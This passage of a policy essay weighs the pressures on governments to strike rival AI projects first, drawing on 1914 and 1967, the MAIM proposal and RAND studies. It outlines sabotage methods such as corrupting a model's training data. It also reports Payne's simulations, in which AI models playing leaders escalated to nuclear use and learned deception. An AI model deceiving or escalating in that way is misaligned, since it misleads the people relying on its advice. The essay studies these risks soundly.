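A simpler explanation is that Eshkol could wait only because Israel was going to win whatever he did. American analysts had little doubt that it would. Israel sent Washington a gloomier estimate by the Mossad, but the CIA stood by its own forecast. Johnson ordered another review, and analysts from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency then predicted that Israeli armor would break through Egypt's forward lines within several days. In 1972 Chaim Herzog, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said the general staff had never thought Israel was in danger of annihilation. Orient XXI quotes him in an article hostile to Israel's account of the war, but Weizman, who was no critic of the war, said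 much the same that year.

Israel's military superiority surely made the delay less dangerous. If Egypt had been strong enough to overrun Israel in a day, Eshkol could hardly have risked waiting twelve days. But Israel's superiority doesn't explain why he chose to wait.

A stronger army reduces the losses from attacking as well as the losses from waiting. Suppose Israel is so strong that its losses in any war are halved, so that D is 15 and L is 30. With q still at 0.8, the expected loss from waiting is 24, and the generals should still strike. Superiority favors waiting only when Eshkol adds 25 units to D for lost foreign support, which a stronger army does not reduce. D is then 40, and waiting is better by 16 units instead of 7. A strong army therefore gave Eshkol more reason to protect his alliances, but it would have given him no reason to wait if striking first had not risked foreign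 support.

Eshkol and his ministers also did not feel safe. The general staff expected ten thousand dead, and Shapira spoke of suicide. According to Sofer, Hod told the ministers on 2 June that Israel could not defend itself against air attack from within its own borders. The generals were more confident of victory than the ministers, yet they were the ones who wanted to attack at once. Sharon said that speed and momentum would decide the war, not the balance of forces, so he saw an advantage as something to use before it disappeared.

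Leaders' willingness to wait did not closely follow their armies' strength. The Tsar gave way sooner than Eshkol even though he was in a safer position, since Russia had room to retreat and faced little danger of a heavy German attack in the first weeks. Nasser led what the Americans considered the weaker side in 1967, yet he also refused when Amer wanted to strike first.

### How advice reaches a leader

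In *Bureaucracies at War*, the political scientist Tyler Jost asks why some governments start crises that leave them worse off. His answer concerns the rules that govern how information reaches the leader. In what he calls integrated institutions, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers deliberate together and can see and challenge one another's reports. In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader but cannot check the others' reports. Fragmented institutions exclude the agencies from the decision, so officials have little reason to collect information that nobody will use.

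Jost tested this with data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. He found that governments with integrated institutions more often achieved their goals in international crises, according to Mastro's *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025). The design of these institutions predicted results better than whether the country was a democracy. Leaders don't always choose integrated institutions, because well-informed officials are better placed to embarrass or remove a leader.

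One of his cases closely resembles the problem Eshkol faced. In 1999 the Pakistani army proposed seizing heights in the Kargil district of Kashmir, on India's side of the line of control. The country's diplomats had reason to think other governments would not tolerate the operation. But Pakistan's institutions were siloed. A cabinet committee let diplomats, officers and intelligence officials report to Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, but their agencies had few ways to share information with one another, so he was poorly placed to judge the army's advice. He approved the operation, and Pakistan had to withdraw.

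Jost also compares two decisions by Mao Zedong, which is useful because the leader is the same in both. In 1962 Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, the ruler of Taiwan, might invade the mainland. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost says the army and the foreign ministry discussed the threat together. They mobilized troops openly and used a diplomatic channel in Warsaw to ask whether the Americans supported an invasion. The Americans did not, and Mao held back. Eshkol made a similar inquiry when he sent Amit to Washington.

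By 1969 Mao had cut himself off from his foreign policy officials, many of whom the Cultural Revolution had purged. He feared a Soviet attack and had Chinese troops ambush a Soviet force on the border to make Moscow back down. Jost, in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, finds no sign in Soviet records that an attack was coming. The Soviet Union then escalated, opened a second front and made veiled nuclear threats, so Mao brought on the danger he had feared. Jost attributes the difference to the change in institutions, but it is hard to be sure because Mao's politics had also become more radical by 1969.

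Jost's detailed cases come from China, India, Pakistan and the United States, so applying his categories to 1914 and to Israel is an extrapolation. Germany fits the siloed type well. Moltke reported to the Kaiser and Bethmann ran diplomacy, and they had no regular meeting where they had to discuss what the march through Belgium would do to British neutrality. Israel was closer to the integrated type, because the same ministers heard from Rabin about the army and from Eban about Washington, and could weigh one against the other. But it was not fully integrated, since Rabin raised his alarm about Dimona with Eshkol alone, and on 2 June Dayan told the generals to keep the attack plan from the ministers.

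St Petersburg fits this explanation less easily. By 30 July Sazonov, the foreign minister, and Yanushkevich, the chief of the general staff, were sharing everything they knew, and Sazonov telephoned the Tsar from Yanushkevich's office. As a result, Sazonov took the generals' case to the palace. Contact between agencies restrains a leader only if they keep disagreeing in front of him. Jost's theory does not strictly require restraint, since he measures whether governments achieve their aims, not whether they avoid striking first. A well-informed government might attack and succeed, as Israel did.

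Jost warns against judging a decision by its outcome, because reckless decisions sometimes succeed. Israel's victory therefore does not prove that the generals were right to want war on 23 May, or that Eshkol was right to wait.

Mastro also objects that Jost tends to treat the information inside a government as clear and correct, when officials are often guessing too and leaders may fit good information to what they already believe. She adds that nobody knows which kinds of institution gather information fastest, or how much is enough in a crisis. Israel's ministers took twelve days to hear the generals, the diplomats and the Americans, but they would have had only three days if Egypt had attacked on the night of 26 May, as Weizman feared.

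## Who would advise a government on attacking a rival AI project?

In 1914 and 1967, general staffs supplied most of the evidence about the harm of delay. If a government considered attacking a rival AI project, its intelligence agencies and cyber commands would supply that evidence. They would estimate how far the rival had got and how long the chance to act would last, and they would design ways of stopping the project. More is known about how this would work in the United States than in China.

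### Estimates, options and deadlines

A general staff in 1914 could count divisions and calculate how long trains would take to move them. Analysts can count some of what goes into an AI project, such as chips and electricity, but its progress also depends on research ideas and how well an unreleased model performs. An intelligence agency needs informants or access to the developer's computers to learn about those, so few people outside the agency could check its estimate.

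The first option would probably be sabotage. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the proposal that states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Its supporters expect cyberattacks on data centers or even physical strikes, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Attackers usually have to find a way into a network long before they use it, and the defender can close it at any time by replacing equipment or noticing the intruder. A cyber commander could therefore truthfully tell a president that the chance to act might be gone next week. The president would be no more able to check this than Bethmann was when Moltke told him that Germany's position was getting worse "by the day".

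Intelligence agencies also have a reason to oppose an attack. Sabotage often exposes the access an agency uses to watch the project, so the agency might lose its best source just when the government needs to know whether the attack worked. Moltke had no comparable reason to oppose mobilization.

### Who approves an American cyberattack

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. Cyber Command attacks and defends networks for the armed forces. Since Cyber Command began operating in 2010, its commander has also led the NSA. Under a 2016 law, the government can separate the two posts only if the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certify that this would not weaken Cyber Command unacceptably.

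One person therefore has to weigh the intelligence an attack would lose against the damage it would do. That may produce a more balanced recommendation than two rival agencies might. But the president would get it from the officer who ran much of the spying on the project and would also command the attack.

A 2012 directive from President Barack Obama required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have serious consequences. President Donald Trump replaced it in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allowed him to delegate authority over some military cyber operations to the secretary of defense. According to press reports in 2022, the Biden administration gave other departments more say but left most of the delegated authority in place. The rules are classified, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which operations still need the president's approval.

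Congress also made military cyber operations easier in 2018. An intelligence agency needs a written finding from the president before it carries out a covert action, and the congressional intelligence committees have to be told. Congress classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which exempts them from both requirements. The Pentagon instead notifies the armed services committees of sensitive operations within 48 hours after they occur. The same law let the military respond to hacking campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. This provision would not by itself cover an attack on a Chinese AI project, because training an AI model is not hacking.

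A defense secretary is very unlikely to sabotage a Chinese project without asking the president. Delegated authority probably matters more at an earlier stage, when Cyber Command breaks into networks so that it can offer the president the option of sabotage later. Officers could create that option, and the fear of losing it, before any president had considered an attack.

### The Super Intelligence Force

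On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence two months earlier. Clayton heads the country's intelligence agencies and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026).

Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists three other members of the Super Intelligence Force: Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

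The name of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" does not refer to AI far better than humans. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* adds that the order also calls for a proposed federal definition. Until the government adopts one, an official warning that China is building "Super Intelligence" could mean only that China is building AI. A president deciding whether to attack would need to know whether his analysts meant AI in general or AI far better than humans.

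The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role the federal government should play. It will also examine how the government learns of AI-related breaches and hacks. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) mentions outreach to consumers, religious organizations and AI companies. None of these announced tasks includes planning or approving an attack on a foreign project.

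The force gives Clayton two duties that could conflict. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*, he described his duty as providing intelligence that is "timely, objective, and independent of political considerations." The force exists to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying "the risk of not being first is high." If analysts concluded that China was about to overtake the United States, Clayton would present their estimate to the president while leading the effort to prevent that outcome.

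Clayton is a lawyer who has been a financial regulator and a federal prosecutor. Michael, the force's Pentagon member, came from business, where he was an executive at Uber. Studies of how professional officers view military force therefore provide little information about these men. The generals would advise the president separately, through the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

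A president can also ignore his intelligence chief. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. In June Trump said she was wrong and ordered the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. An estimate that a rival AI project is years from success might not stop a president who already wanted to attack.

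### The CNAS proposal

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to start preparing for such a decision. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, wrote its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how the United States and China would compete. His recommendations include an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. He also wants the government to track what goes into AGI and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. RAND has already run exercises on AGI crises, which Predd, Chessen and Smith describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025).

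TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's discussion of force. He suggests the United States might sabotage a Chinese system by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls bombs and missiles the final and most dangerous option. Stokes was asking the government to study that option and consider the risk of a general war, although the headline makes this sound like a call to bomb China.

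One possibility he raises is striking data centers before China develops AGI. This would be a preventive strike, since it would not require any sign that China was about to attack, though *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times calls it a "preemptive strike".

At an online event in early September, Stokes said the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. There is a good case for agreeing on a standard of evidence before a crisis, because a president could then ask whether the agencies had met it.

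But the same agencies would set the standard, collect the evidence and advise on the attack. If they ask only what would justify an attack, they may neglect evidence against one, such as signs that the project has stalled or that China could rebuild it within months. Agencies that would not take part in the attack could help by setting some of the tests.

Stokes's own analysis makes a standard harder to write. He warns that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case no agency could say with confidence that China was a month away from it. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not always work. If he is right, a president would have more time than a warning of AGI's arrival suggested.

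William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it reckless to bomb data centers over what China might do with them later, because it could lead to war between two nuclear-armed countries. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Global Times compares the idea to terrorism and warns that any country's computing centers or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat. As a state newspaper, it has an interest in making the American debate look extreme, but China could also apply that label to American data centers.

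Three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on privately owned data centers. But Iran was already at war with the United States and was hitting commercial cloud services in nearby states, so the attack is a poor guide to what would happen if the United States struck an AI project inside China in peacetime.

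### The Chinese side

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In April 2024 the army reorganized its cyber units into a Cyberspace Force directly under the commission. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, also spies on foreign computer networks. These two organizations are the closest Chinese counterparts to Cyber Command and the NSA but, unlike the American pair, don't share a head below the top leadership.

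In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. That left Xi with only one colleague on the commission, the officer in charge of discipline. The senior officers who would normally give Xi military advice had seen what could happen to their predecessors, and they may have become less willing to tell him that a plan was too risky or to urge him to adopt one.

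Outsiders do not know who would estimate American progress for Xi, whether his advisers have discussed sabotaging an American laboratory, or even whether the leadership is trying to build AGI. Stokes calls China's approach a messy mix in which AGI is becoming more important but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence in 2025 that the leadership was directing an AGI effort, though he acknowledged that he could not see into the defense sector.

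Chinese leaders have more power than American ones to demand help from their own AI companies. According to Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), a 2017 law obliges every Chinese organization and citizen to assist the intelligence services. He adds that no company can refuse the party, although practical problems slow the military's use of civilian technology. Developers of AI products for the public must also register them with the government and pass a security assessment. Xi's officials can therefore learn a good deal about Chinese AI by asking, but they would need to spy on American companies to learn what those companies have not released.

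American analysts can download and test many of the leading Chinese models. But as of June 2026, by Remler's count, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. He wants the department to publish each assessment within 72 hours of a model's release, and he wants the Energy Department to set up a classified testing program. Such tests would show how good China's released models are, not how close an unreleased one is to AGI. But they would give a president some evidence that did not come from an intelligence agency or Cyber Command.

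### Experts outside the government

In 1914 the people who best understood the German railway plan worked for the general staff, but many of the people who best understand how to build an advanced AI system work for private companies. An American government would need their help to judge a Chinese project or decide which part of it to sabotage. These engineers could give the president the independent check that Bethmann lacked by challenging an agency's claim that a rival was weeks from success. But they might not be allowed to see the secret evidence, and their employers would profit if a Chinese competitor were crippled.

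The argument for striking first could come from civilians rather than soldiers. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American officials adopted the ideas after ChatGPT's release that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Some of the people it names had moved between research on AI and government. These beliefs could persuade a president that the chance to act was running out, even before any general gave advice. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, says in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that there are "whispers in war colleges and military journals and even shouts from Silicon Valley" about bombing data centers. He considers such talk irresponsible.

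### An attack that needs no mobilization

Bethmann worried that the Social Democrats might not support the war, and Eshkol could not go to war with half his cabinet opposed. A cyberattack requires no reservists and could begin without the public knowing, which can make it easier to approve. In June 2019 Trump called off air strikes on Iran because of the number of people they might kill, but according to press reports he let Cyber Command attack Iranian military computers that week.

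Secrecy reduces the number of people who can object, but it also removes one of the pressures Eshkol faced. Israel could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long, whereas a cyber unit can hold access to a network for months at little expense to the economy. The public and China would both notice a bombing, however, and the president would have to prepare for retaliation by a nuclear power.

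### Advice from AI models

A government deciding whether to attack can now ask an AI model for advice, which Moltke's staff and Rabin's could not. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how AI models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis by having Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. His paper, published online in February 2026, had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

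According to King's College London, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's 21 games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools and gave little sign of a moral barrier to using them. GPT-5.2 was somewhat more restrained, limiting its strikes to military targets or calling them "one-time". Payne also found that GPT-5.2 was fairly passive in open-ended games but much more aggressive under a deadline, which officers also create when they warn that the window for an attack is closing.

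The models also learned to deceive, and Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that he was surprised by how easily they grasped the uses of deception. Claude won 67 percent of its games, so some of the escalation may have been a sensible way to win a simulation with no real deaths.

In Payne's games, three models played national leaders rather than advising them. A staff officer would more likely ask a model to summarize intelligence, predict the rival's response or criticize a plan. Newer models may also behave differently. The results are still a good reason to test any model on crises with and without deadlines before a staff relies on it.

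Governments are already using AI to imagine what a rival would do. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, ran a cyber crisis exercise in which members of Congress played the American side and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says the agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That record includes few attacks that China considered and rejected, so the agent may make Beijing look more aggressive than it is. An adviser who relied on it could overestimate the danger of waiting.

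If the NSA, the Pentagon and the White House staff all consulted the same model, they might all repeat the same mistake, and the president could take their agreement for independent confirmation. In 1967 Eshkol learned from the disagreement between Israeli and American analysts because they had reached their estimates separately. The president would also probably be relying on a model built by a company competing with the Chinese project.

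## Would governments be pressed to strike a rival AI project first?

The case for attacking a rival AI project would rest on a forecast, as Conrad's and Moltke's cases for war did. Advisers would tell their leader that a rival would soon be too powerful to resist but could still be stopped. Some writers on AI expect governments to find this argument so persuasive that they would almost certainly resort to sabotage. Analysts at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the American government, think war is unlikely, but they also think the odds depend heavily on what leaders believe about AI.

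### From espionage to bombing data centers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that governments would attack a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, since the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or might release a system nobody could stop. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

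In their account, states would begin with espionage to learn how far the rival had got, then move to covert sabotage. Hackers could quietly spoil a model's training, or an employee could tamper with its data, so that it performed worse than its developers expected. If that failed, attackers could openly disable a data center's cooling or power supply, and after that use bombs and missiles. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post that praises the paper's candor, quotes its description of such strikes as "likely unnecessary". It also quotes a warning that in dire circumstances states might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

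The covert steps are the easiest to approve but the least useful for deterrence. A developer who blames a failed model on a software bug learns nothing about another government's resolve. To deter anyone, a government would have to reveal that it could sabotage the project, and it might then lose the access it needed to do so.

An attack at any of these steps would normally be preventive. A defense of MAIM in the online magazine AI Frontiers argues that states could not trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would regard its sole access as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". But the rival would be about to gain new power, not necessarily about to attack.

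MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation, which a government can carry out after the enemy strikes because some of its missiles would survive. MAIM relies on the threat of an attack that must come before the rival succeeds. A Cold War president who doubted a warning could wait, at least in principle, but a president relying on MAIM might lose the only chance to act by waiting, which is close to the position Moltke's plan put Bethmann in.

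### What would make an attack more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for judging when AGI might lead to preventive war. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables in RAND's version of the study. The table also shows who in Washington would probably supply each estimate. These assignments are inferred from the agencies' roles and are not part of RAND's framework.

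| What leaders have to judge | Belief that favors attacking | Likely source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The shift in power | AGI will make the rival much stronger, quickly and for good. | Intelligence agencies, with AI companies |
| The effectiveness of force | An attack would stop the project. | Cyber Command and other military planners |
| The cost of force | The rival would not retaliate severely. | Intelligence agencies, military planners and diplomats |
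| Whether conflict is inevitable | The rival will attack or coerce us once it is stronger. | Intelligence agencies and diplomats, though presidents often have their own view |

The security establishment would help make all four estimates and would dominate the second, whether a strike would work. The comparison of losses that explained Eshkol's delay covers the other three but assumes that a strike would work. Israel's generals had good reason to think they could destroy much of Egypt's air force, but an attack on an AI project might only delay it.

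Burdette and Demelash found that the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

After working through three scenarios, the RAND researchers concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The published abstract of RAND's version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, adds that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. Hendrycks and his co-authors are mainly concerned with preventing a monopoly, so they treat the less likely of these two kinds of attack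 as the normal state of affairs.

Several things could explain this difference. A state that had AGI would know what it could do, while a state trying to stop a rival from building it would have only estimates. The state with AGI could also use it in the attack and might fear retaliation less. The nearest historical case is the American debate of 1950–54, when two presidents refused to strike first even though the country's nuclear lead was shrinking.

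Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that, given the RAND study, convincing officials of how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack, even though they arguably need to know. A general could use a scientist's warning to argue for sabotage, even if the scientist wanted stricter safety rules.

### How belief in a first-mover advantage changed advice

RAND has tested something like this in its exercises on AGI crises. In six runs of one scenario, Predd and colleagues asked participants to advise the president on a response, in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. The participants first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then an American AI company announced that it had passed a threshold it claimed was AGI, and asked for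 government support.

Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also took more seriously options that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about falling behind China were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

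The exercises compared people with different beliefs, not soldiers with civilians, so they provide no evidence that officers would be more aggressive. They suggest that a single belief about technology can make advisers want to skip the procedures that would let someone challenge that belief. The participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gave a durable advantage. They risked nothing by recommending an aggressive option in a simulation, so a real committee might be more careful.

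A country can be ahead in AGI without having a lasting advantage. RAND has also built an economic model of two competing countries to study when a temporary lead becomes one that the rival cannot reverse. The accompanying report warns against overreacting to a passing lead and against failing to notice when an early advantage is becoming permanent. An intelligence agency might be right that China was six months ahead without knowing whether that lead would last.

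### Would leaders believe the forecast?

Delaney restates the argument for MAIM as three claims, each depending on the one before. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China then sabotages the American project, or threatens to. The third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Each added claim makes the whole argument less likely to be true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones (an invented figure), the chance that all three were true would be about 34 percent.

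Some failures of MAIM would be dangerous. If the first claim is false, there may be no crisis. But if the first two are true and the third is false, China attacks and the United States keeps going or retaliates, and MAIM would have helped to start a war it was meant to prevent.

The first claim may be false because leaders don't take superintelligence seriously. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction without concrete evidence. This would be bad for safety but would make preventive war less likely. They also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, and they see repeated American decisions to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing either.

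Leaders could change their minds quickly, and some of the people trying to persuade them have an interest in the outcome. Rendall and colleagues note that the technology industry does much of the lobbying about a race with China. They compare this to earlier groups with privileged information that exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain from confrontation. Van Evera described armies exaggerating threats to win larger budgets. An AI company might do the same to win subsidies or avoid regulation, without wanting anyone to bomb a data center.

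Even leaders who believed in superintelligence would have trouble knowing when it was close. Rendall and colleagues observe that measurements of what AI can do are often imprecise, so two governments could draw opposite conclusions about the balance of power from the same project. If one had secretly compromised the other's networks, both might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

The article in AI Frontiers describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and so improve very fast, as the most likely route to dominance. An intelligence agency could look for this more specific warning sign instead of trying to recognize superintelligence itself. But AI systems already do much of the engineering work at leading developers, and a spy would struggle to tell when people had stopped making the important decisions. Attackers would strike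 projects years from success if they set the threshold too low, and might strike too late if they set it too high.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that most of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could make the world more stable by shortening that period. Her argument depends on AGI's arrival being clear when it happens, and Stokes doubts in the CNAS study that it will be. Faster development would also leave less time to check a warning.

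### Would an attack stop the project?

Bombing a data center destroys chips and buildings but not what the researchers know. A determined government could rebuild, disperse its computers and guard them better. Attackers would have to decide whether a delay was worth the risk of war, and then perhaps whether to attack again.

Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could end a rival's program. They list writers with different views on the question, including Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), whose *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* is an early RAND commentary on MAIM. The record so far supports the doubters. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of the strategic results people expected. But he thinks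 AI will relieve the main constraint, the shortage of human experts. A state might then find it easier to sabotage AI projects just as it became more afraid of them.

A supporter of MAIM could answer that sabotage doesn't have to end a project, because a delay of several months might be enough to bring the rival to negotiate or to let the attacker catch up. This is a fair reply if the rival accepts the delay. If the rival instead hides its project and works faster, the next decision will be harder, because spies will know less and both sides will be angrier.

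China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very rapidly. The forum post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* summarizes the usual criticisms of the threat's credibility: an attack could bring massive retaliation, there may be no obvious event to trigger it, and states that fear losing everything will accept very high risks.

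A high tolerance for risk could support MAIM by making a frightened state willing to attack, but it could also undermine MAIM by making the state building superintelligence unwilling to stop. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and his co-authors say officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Officials willing to take that risk might continue even if another state threatened their data centers.

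### Why both sides might sabotage anyway

Governments could sabotage each other even if no adviser was especially warlike. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins by treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The invented payoffs below show how such a game works, with the American payoff listed first.

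| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by refraining. The United States does better by sabotaging in either case, and China faces the same payoffs. Both therefore sabotage and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained.

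In RAND's model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated encounters did not help cooperation in this model, although they often do in games of this kind because players can punish one another later.

MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will make both sides hold back, but in this game both sides sabotage each other. That result depends on the payoffs. If sabotage brought a serious risk of nuclear war, the United States might get a payoff of 0 by sabotaging China when China had refrained, and refraining would then be its better choice. A cyber commander who underestimated the risk of retaliation could therefore make sabotage look like the obvious choice.

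### Riding it out

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing to live through a rival's breakthrough instead of attacking to prevent it. In nuclear strategy, a force can "ride out" an attack if it can survive the first strike and still retaliate. Missile submarines gave both superpowers such a force, so neither had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons.

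Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They say the aim is to avoid disaster however AGI develops and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

If AGI turns out to depend on very large data centers, Burdette and Demelash's RAND study also recommends dispersing and hardening them and building spares, so that no single attack could cripple the program. An attacker would then expect to gain less. A defensive plan would have given Bethmann more time in 1914 for the same reason.

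Resilience conflicts with MAIM, though, because MAIM depends on each side being able to sabotage the other. A state with well-protected data centers might feel free to pursue superintelligence alone, and its rival might see the new defenses as a reason to attack before they were finished. Rideout would also be of little use if superintelligence brought an advantage too great to counter. The argument for rideout is strongest if a first breakthrough is important but survivable, and that is also when a preventive attack would be the greatest mistake.

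In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the three writers of the early RAND commentary on MAIM, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. He accepts that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared subjugation. Assurance is meant to reduce that fear, but a promise not to exploit superintelligence would be hard to verify and, as the defenders of MAIM say, hard to trust.

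### What civilian leaders could do

Several writers have proposed preparing alternatives before a crisis. The most developed are the two RAND proposals, Rideout and Mazarr's mixture of restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) more generally urges the government to identify practical steps now, since it could be forced to make decisions within the decade. In another RAND exercise, officials playing the president's senior security committee faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Predd and colleagues report that finding out who was responsible became a key need, because it would shape the international response. A president who suspected Chinese sabotage of an American project would need to rule out an accident or an AI system acting on its own before retaliating.

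The history of 1914 supports planning alternatives to a strike early. If officials hadn't already prepared an option short of sabotage, a president who asked for one might be told it was impossible, as Moltke told the Kaiser. Civilians should therefore see and discuss the plans before a crisis, including a nonviolent one. This last point is inferred from 1914 and isn't a recommendation in the AI studies.

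Better intelligence would help too. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring how much computing power other countries devote to AI. This would give a president something firmer to go on than guesses about a rival's ideas. But an agency could measure China's computing power accurately and still be wrong about what China was using it for.

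The remaining safeguards are inferences from the two crises. One is to get a second estimate from people who would take no part in an attack, as Eshkol did but Bethmann did not. A president could ask an allied government, or engineers with security clearances and no financial stake in the result, to examine the same evidence. The second estimate may not be calmer, though. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside critics called Team B write a rival assessment of Soviet power. It was more alarming than the agency's own, and much of it proved wrong.

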